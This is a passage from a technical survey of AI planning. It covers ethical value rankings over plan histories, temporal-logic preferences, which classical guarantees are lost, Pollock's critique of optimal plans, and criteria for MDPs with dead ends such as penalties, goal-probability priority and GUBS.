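One extra fact is therefore enough to track whether φ S ψ holds, however long the history. In one of their examples, a passenger must always pay the fare before boarding a bus. The planner needs a fact for "the passenger has paid and has not boarded since". Paying makes it true, boarding makes it false again, and boarding while it is false breaks the rule.

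A formula about the future is harder to track because the planner has to allow for every way the history might continue. The standard method builds an automaton, which processes the states one at a time and stores just enough information to determine whether the formula holds at the end. In the worst case, the number of its memory states grows exponentially with the length of the formula, or doubly exponentially if each input must lead to exactly one memory state. Formulas about the past can express the same properties and avoid one of those exponentials. But the best known methods for translating one kind of formula into the other can take triply exponential time, so it is better to write a value about the past from the start if it is easy to state that way.

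The extra facts also repair an argument about plan length. In goal planning, we can cut everything between two occurrences of the same state. But if a robot has to visit the ward and end where it started, that cut removes the whole trip. Once the state records the visit, the states before and after the trip differ, so cutting between identical states is safe again.

The records make each value a condition on the final state, so each value can become a soft goal. Each soft goal on level k has worth (N + 1)^(m − k), and all the original actions have zero cost. Keyder and Geffner's translation then produces a classical problem in which a plan's cost is the total worth of the values it does not satisfy. At degree 3 in the blocked corridor, away from the theatre, (ask, move) does not satisfy prompt delivery and costs 1, while (horn, move) does not satisfy quiet and costs 3. An ordinary cost-optimal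 planner therefore returns (ask, move). The plan it finds is also non-dominated in the qualitative ranking, since any plan that dominated it would cost less.

In *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2021) also translate ethical preferences into soft goals. They extend a planning problem with *ethical rules*, which express preferences among a plan's ethically relevant features, and compile the extended problem into PDDL. The rules are meant to capture several ethical theories and combine their strengths, whereas Grandi and colleagues define one kind of ranking and leave the choice of values open. Because the rules are compiled into soft goals, a planner that already handles soft goals needs no new search method for ethics.

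### Preferences that a plan can partly satisfy

*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) had already combined temporal formulas with degrees of satisfaction. In its example, Claire is tired and hungry and wants to end up at home and fed. She can cook, order in or go to a restaurant. A preference in the paper's language is a list of temporal formulas, each with a number from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst), and a history gets the number of the first formula it satisfies. Claire's food preference gives 0 to eating spaghetti, 0.4 to pizza and 0.5 to crêpes. Her preference about effort gives 0 to ordering in, 0.2 to cooking without leaving home, 0.7 to a restaurant and 0.9 to cooking after going out.

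The language offers several ways to combine preferences. *Lex* compares the most important one first, and *sum* adds up the numbers. The results for four possible evenings are as follows:

| Evening | Food | Effort | Rank by *lex*, food first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Buy ingredients and cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
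| Order pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |

Under *lex*, Claire goes to the restaurant, because nothing can make up for eating something other than spaghetti. Under *sum*, she orders pizza, which she likes much less than spaghetti but takes the least effort. A third rule, *leximin*, treats the preferences as equally important and compares the best-satisfied preference of each evening first. It also ranks pizza highest, but it ranks the restaurant above crêpes, whereas *sum* ranks those two equally.

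This language can therefore express degrees of satisfaction and, with *sum*, compensation between values, but someone has to decide that pizza is 0.4 away from ideal. Users may choose words such as "good" and "bad" instead of numbers, but words can't be added. The language also ranks every pair of histories, so no two plans are incomparable. Grandi and colleagues point out that it can't efficiently represent their levels, though it allows lexicographic comparisons.

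Goals also work differently in the two models. Claire's plan must get her home and fed, and her preferences only rank the plans that do. The hospital robot's goals are entries in the ranking like any others. If the robot couldn't ask, standing still would rank above sounding the horn at degree 3.

Bienvenu and colleagues built a planner, PPLAN, for their language. It uses *progression* rather than adding facts in advance. After each action, it rewrites every formula to leave only what the rest of the history must satisfy. "Always at home" stays unchanged until Claire leaves the house, when it becomes false. "Eventually order in" becomes true once she orders.

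PPLAN also gives each unfinished plan an optimistic score, which assumes that every preference that can still be satisfied will be, and it extends the plan with the best optimistic score first. Later actions can never improve on that score, so when a finished plan reaches the front of the queue with its actual score, no plan behind it can lead to a better one. The planner needs a limit on plan length because a sequence of actions that never reaches the goal can keep an ideal optimistic score indefinitely. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if any plan exists within the limit, PPLAN returns a best one. PPLAN was a prototype, and they said it could not compete with the leading preference planners of the time.

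### Experiments with related models

Grandi and colleagues saw testing their model in simple robotics scenarios as the most important next step. Experiments with related models suggest that the computation is manageable, at least on small problems.

*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) builds a weighted automaton from prioritized formulas and uses it to plan a robot's movements on a grid. On 8×8 grids, finding the best plan took at most 0.1 seconds for every formula tested. Building the automaton can take doubly exponential time, but in practice this doesn't happen with the formulas that robot planners commonly use.

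*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses an automaton to record which formulas a history has satisfied so far. In one example, reaching place *a* is best, and reaching only place *b* or neither is less good. The automaton has four memory states, for neither place, only *a*, only *b*, and both. Only the most preferred formula that a history satisfies counts, so reaching both places is no better than reaching *a* alone. In the qualitative ranking of Grandi and colleagues, reaching both would be better than reaching *a* alone if *a* and *b* were values on the same level.

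The most recent of these experiments concerns sets of LTLf objectives that an agent cannot guarantee all at once, a problem close to moral conflict. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) computes strategies, which are rules for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. One version of the problem, max-guarantee synthesis, allows for the worst possible behaviour by the environment. Two others, max-observation and incremental max-observation, let the strategy take advantage of how the environment has actually behaved. A prototype scaled well in the experiments, and the optimisation added only minor overhead.

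## Which guarantees are lost, and what causes each loss

Four things change when a planner ranks histories instead of testing final states. It looks for a best plan instead of any plan that works. The goal becomes one consideration among several. The whole history counts, including states whose effects have disappeared by the end. And if the score can keep rising as a plan gets longer, the lack of a limit on plan length starts to matter. Each change removes different guarantees:

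| Classical guarantee | Cause of the loss | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan returned achieves the goal | several considerations | Every plan returned is non-dominated |
| The planner finds a plan for the goal whenever one exists | several considerations | The planner finds a non-dominated plan whenever one exists |
| The planner can ignore facts that don't affect the goal | several considerations | It can ignore facts that affect neither the goal nor any value |
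| Any two plans are comparable | several considerations | They still are if the ranking uses counts or weights |
| A correct answer is quick to check | optimising | Two given plans are quick to compare |
| The search can stop at the first success | optimising | It can stop at a plan that satisfies every value |
| The search can discard a second route to the same state | judging the whole history | It can do so if the state records what matters about the past |
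| If the goal is reachable, some plan is a correct answer | unlimited horizon | Some plan is non-dominated if there are finitely many yes-or-no values |

Cost-optimal planning makes only the first change, so it loses only the two guarantees that depend on not optimising.

### The goal as one consideration among several

Suppose the hospital robot loses its voice, so that *ask* is no longer available. A person is blocking the corridor, the operating theatre is far away, and the robot's goals rank last. It can still sound the horn and deliver the blood, or it can do nothing:

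| Level | Formula | (skip) | (horn, move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G¬*dangerous* | yes | yes |
| 2 | G¬*annoyed* | yes | no |
| 3 | F *destination* | no | yes |
| 3 | F(*destination* ∧ ¬*delayed*) | no | yes |

The plans tie on danger and standing still is better on annoyance, so the value planner never compares them on delivery. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, standing still scores 12 and (horn, move) scores 11. A classical planner with the goal *destination* would return (horn, move). The value planner leaves the blood undelivered although the robot could have delivered it, so it is neither sound nor complete for this goal.

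The search has worked correctly. If the hospital really ranks a quiet corridor above a delivery, the robot should stay where it is. But the failure to deliver is easy to miss. A classical planner that can't achieve its goal returns no plan, whereas a value planner returns (skip) just as it would return a plan that delivers the blood. Someone has to run the plan through the model to find out that it doesn't deliver the blood.

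Losing *ask* makes a difference because of which values the robot can satisfy together. Call a set of values *maximal* if some plan satisfies all of them and no plan satisfies all of them plus another. Grandi and colleagues prove that every non-dominated plan satisfies a maximal set, whatever the order of the levels. While the robot can ask, it has two maximal sets:

- no danger, no annoyance and delivery, from (ask, move);
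- no danger, delivery and prompt delivery, from (horn, move).

Both maximal sets contain delivery, so the robot delivers the blood under every ranking by levels. If *ask* is removed, the robot can no longer deliver the blood without annoying someone. One maximal set then contains only "no danger" and "no annoyance", so whether the robot delivers depends on the ranking.

The same test works for any goal. If every maximal set contains the goal, every non-dominated plan achieves it. If some maximal set lacks the goal, the best plans will not achieve it under a ranking that puts that set on the top level and all the other values below. If the values don't conflict, the only maximal set contains all of them, so every non-dominated plan achieves the goal.

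#### Adding a value

Now suppose the robot without *ask* starts with a single value, never being dangerous, ranked just above its goals. Away from the theatre, its best plan is (horn, move). The hospital then adds the value of never annoying anyone, also above the goals. The robot stops delivering the blood, although the new value has nothing to do with blood and the goals haven't changed.

In a weighted ranking, several small values can together outweigh the goal even if none does alone. Suppose a delivery is worth 5, and the hospital adds three values worth 2 each, which are to annoy nobody, to make no loud noise and to startle no patients. Standing still satisfies all three, while delivering with the horn violates them all. With only two of these values, the delivery still wins by 5 to 4. With the third, standing still wins by 6 to 5. In a lexicographic ranking, values below the goal can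 never outweigh it.

If an extra requirement changes a classical planner's goal to "*destination* and not *annoyed*", the planner reports that no plan exists. It never drops one part of the goal to achieve the other.

#### Facts that the planner can no longer ignore

For the goal *destination*, only two of the robot's six facts matter, *destination* and *blocked*. A classical planner can ignore the other four, which reduces the 64 possible states to 4. If the planner has to take the robot's values into account, it also needs *annoyed*, *dangerous* and *delayed*, because they appear in the formulas. It needs *theatre* too, because that fact determines whether the horn is dangerous, so it can't ignore any of the six facts.

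The planner can still leave out any fact that affects neither the goal nor a value, such as the colour of the corridor walls. But each new value may require more facts in the model. Cost-optimal planning avoids this as long as each action's cost is the same in every state.

#### Plans that are neither better nor worse

A goal ranks any two plans as equal or one as better, but the qualitative ranking can leave two plans incomparable. For example, (ask, move) and (horn, move) are incomparable if the robot can ask again and all four of its formulas are on one level, because only the first plan avoids annoyance and only the second delivers promptly.

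The same thing happens when people state only some of their preferences. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* extends a user's preferences between formulas to a ranking of histories, and leaves two histories incomparable if those preferences don't determine how they compare. If someone prefers both tea and coffee to water but hasn't compared tea with coffee, a history with tea would be incomparable to one with coffee.

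Treating incomparable plans as equally good can lead a planner to choose a worse plan. With all four formulas on one level, (horn, move) is incomparable to both (ask, move) and (ask), in which the robot asks politely and then stays where it is. A planner that swapped incomparable plans freely could go from (ask, move) to (horn, move) and then to (ask). The final plan is strictly worse than the first, because (ask, move) satisfies everything that (ask) does and also delivers the blood.

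### Optimising

We can check that (ask, move) reaches the destination just by running it, but to check that it is a best plan, we also have to establish that no other plan is better, and running (ask, move) gives no information about other plans.

Grandi and colleagues work out how large this difference is for their qualitative ranking. Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, because a program can run each plan forward to get its history, check which formulas the history satisfies, and compare the results level by level. But it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a set of values is in moral conflict, or whether any plan within a given length limit is better than a given plan.

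Detecting moral conflict is at least as hard as deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan. If the problem's goal is made the agent's only value, the agent is in a moral conflict exactly when no plan exists. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and Bylander (1994) found that only extremely severe restrictions make it easier. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recall in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* that it stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With at most one of each, it is still NP-hard, and nobody knows whether it is in NP.

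Checking that a plan is non-dominated means checking, for each value it violates, that no other plan could satisfy that value along with everything the original plan satisfies on the same level and above.

Away from the theatre, the plan (ask, move) violates only the value of prompt delivery. If the robot's goals rank last, a better plan would have to be safe, quiet and prompt. No such plan exists, so (ask, move) is non-dominated. If the goals rank above avoiding annoyance, a better plan needs only to be safe and prompt, and (horn, move) is both. It is easy to check whether a better plan exists for the robot in the corridor, but in general each check is a planning problem of its own.

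#### The length limit

The result about better plans depends on how the problem states its length limit. In binary, a limit of a million actions takes only 20 digits, so a short problem description can allow very long plans. If the limit is written in unary, with one stroke per action, the description is at least as long as any plan it allows.

With a unary limit, deciding whether a better plan exists is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the better plan itself, since comparing two plans is fast.

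The problem is still hard because it includes Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which is NP-complete. Suppose n facts all start false, each has an action that makes it true, and a plan may use up to n actions. Suppose also that the only thing of value is that a given formula about these facts is true at the end. If the formula is false at the start, a plan is better than doing nothing exactly when it makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a plan exists therefore requires deciding whether any combination of truth values satisfies the formula.

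The published proof of the PSPACE result needs a small repair. To show that polynomial memory is enough, Grandi and colleagues go through the possible plans one at a time, keeping two whole plans in memory. If the limit on plan length is written in binary, a plan may be exponentially long and won't fit. The theorem still holds, because the method of halfway points, which shows that classical planning is in PSPACE, also works here if each state includes the progress made on every formula.

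#### The same price in cost-optimal planning

A planner loses the easy check on its answer whenever it optimises, whether or not it has values. Anyone can confirm that (ask, move) costs 4 and reaches the destination, but confirming that no plan costs less may take as much work as finding the plan did. Optimising doesn't put planning into a harder complexity class, though. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* notes that finding any plan, finding a shortest plan and finding a lowest-cost plan are all PSPACE-complete.

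An optimising planner usually can't stop at the first successful plan it finds, but it can if that plan satisfies every value, as (move) does in an empty corridor. Grandi and colleagues point out that such a plan is necessarily non-dominated. Planning takes more computation when values conflict.

### Judging the whole history

A robot has to get from the blood store to the pharmacy. It can go through an isolation ward, which it should never enter, or along a corridor:

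store → ward → pharmacy

store → corridor → pharmacy

Suppose we use breadth-first search to look for a plan that ends in the pharmacy and satisfies G¬*ward*, and the domain file lists the move into the ward first. The search reaches the pharmacy through the ward, rejects that plan because its history breaks the rule, and marks the state {pharmacy} as seen. It then reaches the pharmacy along the corridor, but discards this second plan without testing it because {pharmacy} is already marked. The queue runs empty, and the search reports that no acceptable plan exists.

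A goal planner can safely discard the second arrival because the robot's options depend only on its current state and success depends only on the final state. With a value such as G¬*ward*, the options are still the same after either route, but success also depends on the route.

We can fix this by adding a fact, *trespassed*, that becomes true when the robot enters the ward and stays true from then on. The two arrivals are now different states, {pharmacy, trespassed} and {pharmacy}, so the search keeps both, and the plan along the corridor passes the test.

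Each record can double the number of possible states. Without its three records (*delayed*, *annoyed* and *dangerous*), the hospital robot's model would have 8 possible states instead of 64. But (ask, move) and (horn, move) would then both end in the state {destination}, and the search would keep whichever it found first.

#### Keeping the better route

A* search deals with two routes to the same state by keeping the cheaper one, so we might hope to keep whichever route has the better score so far. This can fail too. Suppose that never entering the ward is worth 3 and never using the stairs is worth 2. The robot can reach the pharmacy through the ward, which loses 3 points, or by the stairs, which loses only 2. Now suppose its next delivery has to go through the ward:

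| Route to the pharmacy | Points lost on arrival | Points lost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| through the ward | 3 | 3 |
| by the stairs | 2 | 5 |

If the robot has already been through the ward, it loses no more value by going there again. Ordinary action costs are different because the remaining actions cost the same whichever route the robot took.

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock sees this feature as a reason not to treat general aims as goals. If a planetary rover had the goal of always avoiding sandstorms, getting caught in one would make the goal unachievable and leave the rover no reason to shelter from the next. He suggests that the rover instead form a new goal each time it detects a storm.

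#### Loops and pauses

For "never" rules, the classical limit on plan length holds even without records. Cutting the loops out of a plan only removes states from its history, so it can't add a visit to the ward. If any plan reaches the pharmacy without entering the ward, then some plan does so in at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions, where n is the number of facts. But without records, the search can't safely discard a second route to the same state, because the route it keeps may be the one that breaks the rule.

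Values about timing can make *skip* useful. If the robot should pause at a door before going in, it needs an action that changes nothing, so the planner can no longer leave such actions out.

### An unlimited horizon

Classical planning doesn't limit the length of plans, but this loses no guarantee, because a solvable problem with n true-or-false state variables never needs a plan of more than 2ⁿ − 1 actions. Ranking histories by yes-or-no values is also safe, because if any plan exists, there is one that no other plan beats. With v values, histories can satisfy at most 2ᵛ different sets of them. If we start with any plan and keep switching to a better one, each switch leads to a new set, because the ranking has no cycles. After at most 2ᵛ − 1 switches, no better plan is left.

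The hospital robot has infinitely many plans, since it can always add another *skip*. But its four formulas allow only 12 combinations, because a prompt delivery is also a delivery. It can therefore improve its plan at most 11 times, so some plan is always non-dominated.

This argument fails if the score can keep rising. Suppose that finishing a task at step t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t:

| Step at which the agent finishes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | never |
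|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

Waiting one more step always adds 1/(t(t + 1)) to the reward. For every plan that finishes, a better one finishes later, so every plan is dominated. An agent that waits as long as waiting increases the reward never finishes and receives no reward.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses this example to show what can go wrong when an agent has no fixed lifespan. An agent with m steps to live should finish at step m, so it waits longer as m grows. In the limit it waits forever, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

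Planning only a short way ahead doesn't help if the planning window moves along with the agent. With a window of two steps, finishing at the next step always beats finishing now. The same is true when the next step arrives, so the agent keeps revising its plan and never finishes.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives another example, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. If it has 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it has 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, so it never takes one.

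In both cases, each decision to wait looks right, but together the decisions produce the worst possible outcome. Barrett and Arntzenius describe a similar conflict in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*. Their agent makes the greatest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions, but ends up worse off than an agent that makes the least possible profit on each.

The usual response is to discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward in the first example is 0.9ᵗ(1 − 1/t), which is highest at step 4. Discounting always leaves a best time to finish if the original rewards can't exceed some fixed amount, because the discounted rewards eventually shrink towards zero.

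Discounting may not work if rewards grow without limit. *Why wait?* (2026) considers an agent with a resource that grows by a factor A at each step, and a reward equal to the amount consumed. If γ is the discount factor, the agent should consume everything at once when γA is less than 1, and never consume anything when γA is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent should consume everything now if the resource grows by 5% a step, and wait forever if it grows by 20%.

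### Pollock's argument against optimal plans

Pollock posed a puzzle of this kind in 1983, recounted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, and we must decide when to drink it. In *Against Optimality*, he argues that outside small, artificial problems there is usually no optimal plan, even when waiting brings no benefit.

He starts by arguing that agents should choose whole plans instead of single actions. For example, a truck that can safely carry one ton has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The best single trip may be to take both loads at once and risk damaging the springs. If there is time, two trips are better, but an agent can see this only by comparing plans.

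If agents choose between plans, a natural rule is to adopt a plan only if no competing plan is worth more. Two plans compete, in Pollock's sense, if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out one of them alone. His example is an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 5 and delivering it to office 2 is worth 4. Office 1 seems the right choice. But the robot could also do something unrelated, such as recharging its battery, which is worth 3:

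| Plan | Worth |
|---|---|
| deliver to office 1 | 5 |
| deliver to office 2, then recharge | 7 |
| deliver to office 1, then recharge | 8 |
| deliver to office 2, recharge, then run another errand worth 2 | 9 |

Each plan in the table competes with the one above it and is worth more. As long as the robot can find more errands, every plan has a better competitor, so the robot could never adopt a plan under this rule. We can't solve the problem by banning plans that combine unrelated tasks, because that would also ban the two trips with gold and silver.

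To avoid this problem, Pollock considers comparing only *universal plans*. These cover everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence, so nothing can be added to them. But they are far too large to construct. An agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than Pollock's figure for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

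#### Testing the argument

The hospital robot has infinitely many plans, but it can still have a best one, because when its goals come last, no action added after (ask, move) can improve the ranking. Pollock allows an exception for "toy problems", in which the planner can search a manageably small set of alternatives. The exception should be wider and cover every case in which plans can't be improved indefinitely, including any in which the agent has finitely many yes-or-no values.

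The office robot also runs out of improvements to its plan if it has a fixed list of errands, because once the plan includes every errand worth running, there is nothing left to add. Such a plan is much smaller than a universal plan, since it doesn't need instructions for situations that will never arise.

Pollock could reply that a real agent's list of goals is never fixed. For example, a rover that sees a sandstorm coming acquires a new goal. This is a good reason to keep revising plans, but it shows only that the best plan changes when the agent's goals change, just as it does when a hospital adds a value.

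The endless-delay example supports Pollock's conclusion much better. It needs no unrelated errands, and it applies even to universal plans, since a life in which the agent finishes at step 101 is better than one in which it finishes at step 100. However, "optimal" still has a clear meaning here. A plan is optimal if no other plan is better, and in this example no plan meets that definition. An earlier version of the paper, Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, therefore overstates the result in its abstract, which claims that "optimality cannot be defined for plans". The examples support only the weaker claim that optimal plans sometimes don't exist.

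Pollock also objects that real agents couldn't be expected to find optimal plans even where they exist. The PSPACE results partly support him, but finding any plan is just as hard in the worst case, and large problems can be easy to solve. One of his own examples, a puzzle about clearing 300 blocks from a table, has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible states, but he reports that everyone he tried it on quickly found the optimal plan.

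In place of optimal plans, Pollock proposes that an agent should keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and keep improving it. If EV(M) is the expected value of the master plan M, and M′ is the plan after some change, the agent should make the change if and only if

EV(M′) − EV(M) > 0

This works well for the office robot, which can adopt the delivery to office 1 and add the recharge later without checking whether an even longer plan exists.

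The rule does worse when delay always adds value. If the master plan is to finish at step t, changing it to step t + 1 raises its value by 1/(t(t + 1)), so the rule requires the change. Pollock says that agents must act on the best plan they have found so far, but here that plan is always to wait. An agent that reconsiders at every step will never finish, so it needs another rule for when to stop improving its plan and carry it out.

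## Uncertain outcomes and other agents

Suppose each polite request in the corridor has a 95% chance of working. The plan (ask, move) then has two possible histories, and in one the robot is still stuck behind the person. Asking twice before moving raises the chance of delivery to 99.75%, but no fixed sequence of actions raises it to 100%. If the robot instead watches the person and keeps asking until the way is clear, it delivers the blood with probability 1, although nobody can say in advance how many requests it will need.

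When actions have uncertain effects, a planner can aim to guarantee the goal, maximize the probability of achieving it, or minimize the expected cost of reaching it. If the goal stays reachable whatever happens, one way of acting can do all three. Otherwise, the planner may have to choose between them.

### Policies and expected cost

The standard model for planning with chance is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has states and actions, as a classical problem does, but an action can lead to any of several next states. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. Each action also has a cost or a reward. The probabilities and costs depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "ask if the way is blocked, otherwise move".

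If J(s) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state *s*, it is zero in goal states and elsewhere satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

J(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)]

Suppose again that *ask* costs 3, *move* costs 1 and *horn* costs 10. Once the way is clear, the remaining cost is 1. The best policy from the blocked corridor is to ask, so J = 3 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × J, which gives about 4.16, slightly more than the cost of 4 when a request always works. For larger problems, *value iteration* starts with a guess for every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

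In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, the task is to find a policy that reaches a goal state at the lowest expected cost. The standard definition requires that from every state some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and that any policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite expected cost. An optimal policy therefore has a finite expected cost and must reach the goal with probability 1, so the classical guarantee of reaching the goal still holds.

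Dead ends violate the first condition. In an MDP, a dead end is a state from which every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends for a single policy. For example, if the robot's policy is always to skip, the blocked corridor is a dead end for that policy, even though another policy could reach the goal from there.

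*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) distinguishes problems in which the agent can avoid every dead end from those in which it can't. In the first kind, the policy with the lowest expected cost from the initial state reaches the goal with probability 1. Value iteration over all states does not converge, because the costs of the dead ends keep growing, but a search from the initial state can learn to avoid them. In the second kind, every policy has some chance of failing and therefore an infinite expected cost, so a policy that fails 1% of the time ranks equal to one that fails 99% of the time.

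### A safe route and a risky one

Suppose policy A always reaches the goal in 20 steps, while policy B reaches it in 2 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise hits a dead end. If every step has a cost of 1 and a failed agent keeps accumulating cost forever, A has an expected cost of 20 and B has an infinite one, so A is better by this measure and would be even if it took a million steps.

Discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step is one way to avoid infinite costs. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, A scores γ²⁰ and B scores 0.9γ². At γ = 0.95, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.81. A scores higher only if γ¹⁸ is greater than 0.9, which requires γ to be above about 0.994. Discounting a cost of 1 per step gives the same ranking.

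Koenig, Muise and Sanner observe in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that planners often discount costs "purely for mathematical convenience". Convenience is a poor reason to accept a one-in-ten chance of permanent failure, and someone who picks a discount factor of 0.95 out of habit may not realise that they have accepted it.

Another way is to put a finite cost on failure. If a history that hits a dead end costs D in total, B has an expected cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × D, so A is better only if D exceeds 182. Kolobov and colleagues instead add a penalty to the cost of the steps already taken, so A is better if the penalty alone exceeds 180.

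### Goal probability first

For some tasks, no finite penalty for failure seems high enough. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Everest, where a dead end means somebody dies. They propose ranking policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, and using expected cost only to break ties. They average the cost over successful histories only, because failed ones would make it infinite.

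To find the best policy, their method first computes P\*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state. It keeps only the actions that preserve this probability, removes the dead ends, and replaces each transition probability with

T(s, a, s′) × P\*(s′) / P\*(s)

This is the probability of moving to *s′* given that the agent eventually succeeds. What remains is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

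Ignoring the cost of failed histories can give odd results. Suppose two policies each succeed with probability 0.9. The first takes 5 steps to succeed and 100 to reach a dead end. The second takes 6 steps to succeed and 2 to reach a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues' rule ranks the first higher, because 5 is less than 6. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* proposes a rule that also puts success probability first, but counts the cost of reaching dead ends. That rule ranks the second policy higher, because its expected cost is 5.6 steps and the first policy's is 14.5.

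Both rules favor even a tiny increase in the chance of success, no matter how much time or other resources it takes. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, gives the example of a person with a flight to catch. If leaving earlier always makes them slightly more likely to arrive on time, then under either rule they should leave days in advance.

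### A price for failure

A finite penalty avoids this problem, but its simplest form can rank a state from which the goal is still reachable as worse than a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the dead end's cost of 100.

Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of D. In effect, this adds an action that leads straight to a goal state, much like the *forgo* actions that turn soft goals into hard ones. Every state then has a route to a goal state, so standard methods work again. But an agent that is guaranteed to reach a goal state may now do so by giving up. In the two-policy example, the agent gives up immediately if D is below about 2.2.

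For any one problem, any large enough penalty D produces the same best policies as putting goal probability first. Kolobov and colleagues tested this on 21 problems from two competition domains. A penalty of 500 was large enough in all of them, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster. They know of no principled way to choose D, although they think a suitable value is usually easy to guess.

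A wrong guess for D, the penalty for failing to reach the goal, can give a risky action the same score as a safe one. In one of their examples, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner could choose either.

Crispino proves that no single penalty is safe for every problem. In his definition, a criterion gives goal probability *α-strong priority* if, in every problem, it ranks one policy at least as high as another only when the first policy's probability of success is at least α times the second's. Such a criterion never gives up any chance of success when α = 1, and may give up at most a tenth of that chance when α = 0.9.

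Putting goal probability first satisfies this condition with α = 1. Finite penalties and discounting do not satisfy it for any α above zero. If the penalty D is 500 and the only route certain to reach the goal has a cost of 600, the agent gives up. With a discount factor of 0.95, a route certain to reach the goal in 200 steps scores less than 0.0001, while a 1% chance of reaching it in 2 steps scores 0.009.

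### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, propose a criterion that permits trade-offs but limits them in advance. GUBS stands for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantic". It gives a history with total cost C the utility

U = u(C) + K if the history reaches the goal

U = u(C) otherwise

Here *u* is bounded and falls as the cost rises, and K is a fixed bonus for success. If K is larger than the gap between the bounds of *u*, every successful history is better than every failed one, whatever their costs. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

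This ranking of histories doesn't force the planner to choose the policy most likely to succeed. Let u(C) = 0.95^C, which falls from 1 at zero cost to 0 at infinite cost. Without the bonus, the score would be the same as the discounted reward in the two-policy example. With K = 4, A scores 4.36 and B scores 4.41, so the planner accepts B's risk of failure even though it ranks every success above every failure.

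Freire and Delgado prove a limit on how much probability the planner can give up. If the gap between the highest and lowest values of *u* is 1, a policy can beat one that is more likely to succeed only if the ratio of their probabilities is greater than K/(K + 1). With K = 9, the ratio must be above 0.9, so B can never beat A, whatever the two policies cost. The last column of the following table shows which policy each criterion would choose if A took 2,000 steps instead of 20:

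| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Choice if A takes 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, no penalty | 20 | infinite | A | A |
| Goal probability first | 1 | 0.9 | A | A |
| Total cost of 200 for failure | 20 | 21.8 | A | B |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.81 | B | B |
| GUBS, K = 4 | 4.36 | 4.41 | B | B |
| GUBS, K = 9 | 9.36 | 8.91 | A | A |

Crispino shows that GUBS can give goal probability α-strong priority for any chosen α, without knowing the problem beforehand. None of the other criteria he compares can do this while accepting a slightly lower goal probability to avoid a large cost. As K grows, differences in cost matter less, and utility approaches the step function for which Haddawy and Hanks proved that maximising goal probability is always right.

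A drawback of GUBS is that the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. With K = 4, an agent at the start chooses B. If it has already taken 10 steps when it faces the same choice, it chooses A, which scores 4.21 to B's 4.09, because further costs now make little difference to *u* while the bonus is unchanged. The planner therefore has to include the accumulated cost in the state, which makes the problem larger.

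Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a river that an agent could swim across, at the risk of drifting over a waterfall, or cross safely by a distant bridge. With K = 1, the agent's probability of crossing was above 0.96 at all three current strengths. But at the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower probability of success than penalties or discounting did for the same expected cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to a risk-averse utility function, but the exponential function they used is risk-seeking over cost. With u(C) = 0.95^C, for example, an even chance of 0 or 20 steps scores 0.68, while a certain 10 steps scores 0.60.

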